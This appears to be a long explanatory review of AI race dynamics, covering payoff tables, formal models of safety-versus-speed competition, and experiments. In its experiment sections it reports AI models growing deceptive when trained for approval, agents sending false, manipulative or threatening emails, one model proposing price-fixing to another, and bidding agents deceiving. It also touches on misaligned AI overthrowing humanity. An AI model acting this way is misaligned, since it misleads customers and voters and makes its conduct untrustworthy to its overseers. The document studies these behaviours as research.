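Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that racing may be a mistake even for a selfish racer. She began with an ordinary arms race, in which weapons cost 1 to build and a side that has more of them takes 10 from the other. In what she called the "suicide race", building costs 1 but also destroys everything, so everyone loses 10. Most people worried about AI expect something in between. If there is a 50 percent chance of doom whenever anyone builds, the payoffs are the average of those in the other two games.

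| Payoff to a side that... | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 percent chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| abstains, as does its rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| builds, as does its rival | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| abstains while its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The last column is a stag hunt. With Grace's numbers, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of doom reaches 45 percent. Above 90 percent, abstaining is better whatever the other side does. She stressed that the payoffs were made up, and that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. She argued that nobody should assume an arms race without checking.

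Grace's friends replied that the other side will build AI anyway and its values are probably worse, so even a small hope makes it worth trying to get there first. Grace responded with a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, an unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to make bad use of a victory. If the first side puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero. This is still its best choice, because getting the rival halfway to a safe AI is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one.

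The result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work. If the rival ignored it, a side that gave up the race would get nothing in return. Grace said the models were probably not very good and claimed only that the best speed is far from obvious.

Grace (2026) returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, comparing the AI race to several cities that are each rushing to drag a huge wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies bring in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry doesn't make it wise to bring a horse in, nor does it show that they would refuse to stop if someone talked to them.

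In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the prize is as big as racers think. They start from the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assign: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do and 0 for being left behind. They argue that a leader would find it hard to turn AGI into lasting dominance, because rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centre, and a leader that moved too fast could lose control of its own AI. They therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1. If the rival doesn't race, racing and not racing then have the same payoff, but any small extra benefit from winning would make it a prisoner's dilemma again.

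### A race that nobody can win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody would benefit from winning the race to superintelligence. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They believe nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. On the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* argues that an AI doesn't absorb the preferences of the people nearest to it, so careful and well-meaning builders would die along with everyone else.

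If they are right, every payoff in the three tables that involves a racer falls to 0, while two pacing companies would still expect 47.5 each. A company would gain nothing by racing, whatever its rival did, and would lose its expected 47.5 if the rival paced. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it. They still want monitoring, because some leaders may not be convinced.

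In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), David Tan, who works on finance, starts from a similar fear and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He assumes that the race is already under way, that the loser gets almost nothing, and that a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whichever of them caused it. When a company compares going first with letting its rival go first, the catastrophe is part of both options and cancels out. The company is left with a choice between a small chance of controlling the technology and no chance, so it goes ahead even if it expects to lose by doing so. In this model, a worse catastrophe would not make either company slow down.

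The same reasoning applies in the right-hand column of the stag hunt table, where a payoff of 10 beats 0. It fails in chicken, where a second racer doubles the risk of disaster and the loser has something left to protect. It also gives no reason to race if there is no chance of controlling the technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there is almost none. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that they had not settled how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

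### What the companies believe

Each company decides whether to race based on its own estimate of the odds of disaster, not the true odds, and on its guess about the other companies' estimates. These estimates differ. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "definitely non-zero". If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt for a company that estimates the risk at 15 percent and a prisoner's dilemma for one that estimates it at 5 percent.

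Suppose one company believes the odds in Case A and its rival believes those in Case B. The optimistic company will race whatever its rival does. The worried company knows this, so it races too, expecting a payoff of 10 rather than the 0 it would get by pacing alone. It would have paced if its rival had shared its fears. If the worried company is right about the odds, there is now an 80 percent chance of disaster. If its payoffs were those of chicken instead, it would give way, and the company that saw the least danger would build the technology.

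Companies can also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. If each company thinks that it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster by racing alone, and that its rival has a 60 percent chance, each expects a payoff of 80 from racing alone. Each then sees a prisoner's dilemma but thinks its rival should see a stag hunt.

Better evidence about the risk could therefore change the game, provided that it reaches everyone. Abraham and her RAND colleagues say that countries need a common assessment of the danger, and each must know that the others share it. Aschenbrenner expected this to help little, because he thought governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise how much they could gain by being first. In the earlier formula, evidence that AI is more powerful than people thought might raise *W* along with *D*, leaving the threshold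 about the same.

A company's actions also affect its rivals' beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can persuade the other side that it must race too, and that restraint was never possible. They take no position on how to respond to an opponent who is certain to race no matter what, and they think no real opponent is like that.

### Playing more than once

Because companies replace their models so often, a company can punish a rival's cheating by racing in the next round. Suppose Case A repeats with a new prize each round, and a disaster destroys only that round's prize. Two companies agree to pace until one of them races, after which both will race forever. A company that cheats gets 80 once and then 30 a round, whereas if both keep pacing, each gets 47.5 a round. Neither gains by cheating as long as there is at least a 65 percent chance of another round each time. This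 works only if the companies can detect cheating and don't know which round will be the last.

AGI may not work like this, because whoever builds it first might end the game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI can therefore arrive by chance in any round, and the two countries earn ordinary profits from AI until then. Both can remain cautious if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if they earn more in the meantime by being careful than by hurrying. The nearer AGI seems, the less either country has to lose by cheating, so an agreement that worked for years might fail when the danger is greatest.

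Repetition can also hide the risk of racing. The experiments in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) use a game in which a safe company moves forward one step each round and pays a small cost, while an unsafe one moves one and a half steps. The unsafe choice is better in any single round, but each unsafe round adds to the chance that the eventual winner suffers a setback. A company that considers only the current round will therefore underestimate the risk.

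### More than two companies

Adding a third company can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In Case B, if three companies share the prize when they all pace, each expects a third of 95, or about 32, while a lone racer still expects 40. Pacing is no longer an equilibrium, even though the technology is just as dangerous as before. A lone racer's risk of disaster would have to be above 68 percent to make pacing worthwhile for three companies, and above 90 percent for ten, because each company's share of the prize shrinks as others join while the expected payoff from racing alone stays the same.

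Trust also gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If each of four rivals has an 85 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, all four will keep it only about half the time. More companies also make it more likely that one of them is optimistic about the odds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes this problem with research groups that could each release an AI capable of helping someone design a bioweapon. If one group thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, it can release the system and decide the outcome for all the others.

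## What do mathematical models of technology races predict?

The payoff tables so far gave each company only two choices, to race or to pace. A real company also decides how much safety to give up, and that choice depends on how close its rivals are and what it knows about them. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of this decision. The models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities in them.

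### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

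A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. Teams don't care who wins if enmity is 0, but think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore accepts second place as long as

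*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

A gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 at enmity 1, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. If the gap is zero, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

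If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap is one third. At enmity 1, the average safety level is therefore also one third, and the average risk is 2/3. At enmity 0.5, the leader can be twice as safe with the same gap, and completely safe once the gap reaches 0.5, so the average risk falls to 5/12, or about 42 percent.

These risks are so high because the highest score always wins. A team that is slightly behind can take the whole prize by being slightly more careless, so close rivals push each other's safety towards zero. Outsiders can use test results to roughly judge the gap between released models, but not between unreleased ones. Enmity is harder to observe. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects, and a company's willingness to take these steps may be the best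 available sign of its enmity towards rivals.

### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
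|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, range 0 to 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

A wider range makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less, which lowers the risk in every column. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, because they can't tell when they are in a close race.

Which of the other two columns is safer depends on enmity and the range. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. That becomes very unlikely as the range widens. If teams also know each other's capability, a dangerous race needs only two teams close together at the top, which happens more often. But when enmity is low and the range is narrow, as in the second row, it is safer for teams to know each other's capability as well as their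 own.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. With enmity 1, capabilities ranging from 0 to 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent. But adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

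The warning about information becomes much weaker once luck plays a part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but let the team with the lower score sometimes win. A parameter, *m*, sets how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 10. When small leads are decisive, two states that discover they are level cut safety drastically. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety, and public information is safer than private information because its main effect is to show states that are far apart how large the gap is, which leads them to compete less.

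Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side's own precautions then protect it less. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, that only the winner's safety matters, because several companies release powerful models.

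Researchers can partly observe how decisive a lead is, for example by checking how often the company that was ahead released the next leading model. But past releases may be a poor guide to a race for a single final breakthrough.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Competitors in that model can use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe, so one that is far behind can still gamble.

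*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar ingredients to model a choice between racing and a moratorium. Losing without a disaster is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so *W* plays the same role as enmity. The paper sets a racing country's safety at 0.85. If this means an 85 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a country that raced alone would be sure to win, then breaking a moratorium would be worth 0.85. Two equally capable countries would each expect 1 − *W*/2 from keeping it, so neither would break it if *W* were below 0.3. A moratorium could survive a larger *W* if racing alone didn't guarantee victory.

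### When would a safety rule help?

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when it would be useful to stop developers from skipping safety precautions. In their model, developers must complete a number of steps to win a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed, *v*, and saves the cost of precautions. With probability *p*, however, the unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more.

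If the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Let 1 stand for what each of two safe developers earns per step. The payoffs are then approximately:

| Payoff to a developer that is... | if its rival is safe | if its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | 0 |
| unsafe | 2*v*(1 − *p*) | *v*(1 − *p*) |

Developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 is greater than *v*(1 − *p*), which means that

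*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But copying leads them to safety only if safe developers earn more when half the rivals they meet are safe and half are unsafe. The sum of the top row must therefore exceed the sum of the bottom row, which requires

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, everyone cuts corners and earns more by doing so, and a safety rule would be harmful by this measure. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers cut corners even though they would all earn more by being safe, so a rule would help. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety anyway, so a rule is unnecessary.

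At a risk of 60 percent, for example, a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 1.2, but two that cut corners earn only 0.6 each. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 percent it becomes a stag hunt, because cutting corners against a safe rival no longer earns more than being safe. Developers that copy each other still end up cutting corners until the risk reaches 78 percent. Adding developers widens the range in which a rule helps, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

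In a very long race, the income from each step matters more than the final prize, and developers can take too few risks instead of too many. In the paper's usual example, the market is worth 4 per step and precautions cost 1. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe steps and the developer earns nothing from those, developers settle on safety whatever the risk, even though they would all earn more by cutting corners when the risk is below 33 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

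That conclusion depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. They found the same thresholds for short races when a setback also hits the other developers, but they don't count losses to people outside the race. A 30 percent chance of disaster can therefore count as worthwhile innovation. They also assume that finishing 50 percent faster is worth 50 percent more, which overstates the value of speed if the prize would be just as good a year later.

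A company could estimate the speed gain from its own records of how long safety testing takes. The chance of disaster is much harder to estimate, and the developers in the model learn about it only through each other's losses. Learning this way works for setbacks that happen often and leave survivors.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University model two firms that can respond to each other during the race. Each firm keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. Disaster can strike only while the leading technology is still advancing, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm benefits from a little more progress if the percentage increase in its profits is larger than the added chance of disaster.

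If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point after which a firm would stop if its rival did. Once the firms reach that point, either can stop first, knowing that the other will follow.

If the news arrives late, the firm that stopped first falls behind while its rival keeps going and the danger continues. Racing forever can then become an equilibrium. In the paper's main example, this happens if news of a stop arrives at a rate below

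*rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*)

where *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, *λ* is the rate of disaster, *α* is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With Fudenberg and Koh's values of 0.1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the threshold is one fifteenth. If time is measured in years, the average delay would have to be longer than 15 years, so delay alone seems unlikely to cause a race to ruin if the danger is this great and each firm is sure its rival is rational.

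Distrust is a bigger problem, and faster news can at first make it worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. With the same values and fairly slow news, two rational firms can still both stop on the same date. If the average delay in news is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival would find out soon enough.

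All this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If existing models stayed dangerous, firms would respond to how fast the risk was growing rather than to how high it was. A higher but constant risk would make them race for longer, because they would have less future profit to protect. Incidents involving models already in use could provide evidence on whether existing models stay dangerous. A firm's belief about whether its rival would ever stop is harder to observe.

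Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The danger starts when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety and may grow as the gap widens. With *α* and *β* as before, of the two patterns, only racing can last if the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and only pacing can last if it is above (1 − *g*)*α*. In between, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

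If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety moves at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at 90 percent of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm sees only the models its rival has released, the rival can build a lead in private before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. One of the paper's examples assumes that the danger is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, that safety moves at half of top speed, and that the discount rate is 3. Under these assumptions, firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Companies know their own release delays, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest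 that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could report progress before release.

Armstrong and colleagues worried about what happens when teams learn how close the race is. Teams in their model can learn nothing else, because they choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. A public ranking that shows two companies are level could therefore make a race more dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can see that its rival is speeding up and respond, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up. An inspector who confirms that both companies have slowed down could therefore make a race safer.

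### What makes companies go so fast?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, much as Tan does, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it races, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

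The same critical number determines whether limiting resources would help. Giving each company more resources raises the risk if the number of companies is above the critical number, but lowers it if the number is below, because companies then spend enough of the extra on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors. Nobody can say with confidence which side of the critical number the industry is on, because that number depends on how likely doom is and how much AGI is worth.

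Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

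Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. If all the companies acted as one, they would need only enough to make up for receiving their profits later, which he sets at *r* = 0.25 percent a month. For one of *N* racing companies, the threshold is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The first term is larger than *r* because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the second term, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so the total is about 8.3 percent.

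| Three companies in Gan's main scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but a head start doesn't help win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that sets one pace for all | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

Gan didn't measure the strength of the competition for the prize, which the table seems to show is the main cause of the race. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing companies use half of their computing power for research, and chose *κ* to produce that result. If the real reason they use that much is that their leaders are ambitious or don't believe in the danger, this method would still make the prize look like the cause.

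The split also depends on the order of the calculation. If each company first has to count all of the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent before any change to the prize. Averaged over the two orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* makes companies choose to spend half of their computing power on research.

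Researchers might be able to estimate the value of a head start from how market shares change after one company releases a better model. Outsiders could also check how much computing power goes to research if companies disclosed it. Researchers have no comparable record for estimating the chance of catastrophe.

Gan also finds that the race gets faster and riskier with more companies. Two racing companies take about 28 months with a 53 percent risk, while four or five take about 15 months with an 81 percent risk. This is partly because he assumes that each company accounts for a smaller share of the total danger as others join. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down when others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

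Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company can credibly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what companies would have without it. In his main scenario, when one company almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

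The model also predicts that companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule if each published every advance immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance them all and expose them all to the danger. Real open-source releases are different because companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

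### What happens when safety gets easier?

Companies can offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. In Gan's main scenario, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same pace. But they increase capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements he tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the risk reduction.

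In all these models, safety work either slows development or comes from outside the race. Tan fixes the rate at which safety improves, as do Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. None of the models includes safety work that helps a company release a product sooner, such as making a model reliable enough for a hospital or a bank to buy. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such work would raise a team's score instead of lowering it, so even a team with no concern for safety would do it. Competition would then threaten only the precautions that customers don't notice or don't pay for. Companies could work out how much of their safety work is of each kind by tracking which tests delay a release and which win customers.

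## What have experiments and simulated races shown?

Unlike a mathematical model, an experiment can show what people or AI models actually do when they have to compete. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the best-known such experiment, takes its name from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained AI models to win over an audience, and the models usually became more misleading as well as more popular.

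### Training AI to please a crowd

Batu El and James Zou, of Stanford University, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source. Both models are far weaker than today's best.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 characters, who each chose a version and explained why. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that most of the characters chose. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' explanations.

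El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems. It labeled texts as disinformation if they contained numbers that weren't in the source, and as populism if they used phrases such as "take back". One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though silicone wasn't in the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

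El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3 percent" means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of its contests. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to a low starting rate. The sales and election pairs mix results from different training runs, and the table below separates them.

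| Task, model and training | Contests won | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, winning texts only | 56.3% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, winning texts only | 50.1% | Deceptive marketing | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
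| Elections, Qwen, winning texts only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers, and Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without winning noticeably more often. Overall, problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often every time, but problems increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons.

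Real people also preferred pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback, choosing them 520 times out of 925. But deception can't explain most of that model's success. Even if every pitch that GPT-4o flagged had won, those wins would account for only about 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points by which the model beat an even split.

### Is this a multipolar trap?

El and Zou call their result a race to the bottom, although no seller in the experiment lowered its standards because a rival had. The two versions competing for each customer came from the same model. A company with no competitors could train a model in much the same way, by keeping whichever pitches sold best. The experiment shows that training a model for approval can make it less honest, which is worrying even when companies aren't racing each other.

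A control condition could separate the two explanations. One set of models would sell alone, learning from whether each customer bought anything. Another would train for just as long on the same customers, but against a rival that was also learning. If deception rose equally in both sets, optimising for approval would be enough to explain it. If it rose more with a rival, and kept rising as the rival improved, competition would be part of the cause. To show a trap, the experimenters would also need to find that an honest model lost customers, and that every seller did worse once all of them deceived customers, perhaps because customers stopped believing them.

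*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) included something close to a control, because AI models debated each other with and without a prompt instructing them to compete. They exaggerated a little without the prompt, and also became aggressive and inflammatory with it. But they may simply have been playing the role they thought the prompt called for.

Dishonesty must also give competitors an advantage, or they have no reason to give up honesty. In the baseline tests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding against each other deceived most of the time. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help the agents win. The paper argues that deception becomes more successful once agents learn from repeated bidding.

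### Rival vending machines

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied AI agents that competed with each other in a simulation. Usually, four agents each ran a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and went out of business after ten days of unpaid fees. They could email each other. Their instructions were to run the business profitably, with no mention of honesty.

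Across 20 runs with 13 different models, the agents sent 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues classed 12.6 percent as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. False claims were the most common. More capable models were no worse than the others.

The odds that an agent would send such an email were 1.65 times as high if it was replying to one, and 1.58 times as high if it was short of stock. For an agent with an average chance of 12.6 percent, the first increase would raise the chance to about 19 percent. These correlations are consistent with pressure and bad treatment making agents less honest, but they don't prove it. Li and colleagues compared the models' profits, but not their honesty, with and without rivals, so it is unknown how much competition contributed to the dishonesty.

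In one of the emails about prices, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $3.00 for water. Such a deal lets sellers escape a multipolar trap, because they no longer have to undercut each other, but their customers pay more.

### Fishing until the fish run out

Other researchers have given AI agents a problem like Alexander's lake. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a game called GovSim, in which agents repeatedly decide how many fish to take from a shared stock and discuss what to do. The game ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock collapses.

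Most groups of agents fail to preserve the stock. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to agents that couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Such failures would be mistakes that better foresight would fix, rather than traps. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites related experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

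### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play the race game in which an unsafe company moves one and a half steps a round and a safe one moves one step. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then lose everything, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option. For someone who always chose it, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

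The table shows the average points each player could expect from some simple strategies, and how often players actually chose the unsafe option after the first round.

| Highest risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At the 10 percent risk level there is no trap, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, two reckless players do much worse, yet players still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. One reason may be that a player could gain an advantage by taking a small risk. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, a player could beat an always-safe rival by choosing the unsafe option once, with only a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

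Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who liked gambling would choose differently from those who didn't. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The link was weaker in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, and might have been due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

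The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes mainly from pairs in which both players had just played safe, and it was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead appeared slightly more likely to make another.

Everyone in this experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much risk the same people would have taken without one. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) pooled 45 experiments that tested the effect of competition, with more than 18,000 participants. Competition made people behave slightly less morally on average, but the results varied considerably with the design of the experiment, so a single dramatic result deserves some caution.

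AI models are not a good substitute for human players here. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models in the same race with two to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect because the models reacted differently. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and presenting the same choices differently could change what they did. The title of *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) points to a related problem, which is that a group of AI agents can cooperate about as much as a group of people without its members behaving like people.

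### Playing at being Google or China

Unlike the race game, role-playing games let people negotiate, lie and change their plans. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams choose policies and research projects, some of them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

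Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Some worked at AI companies, insurers or think tanks, and many were students. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

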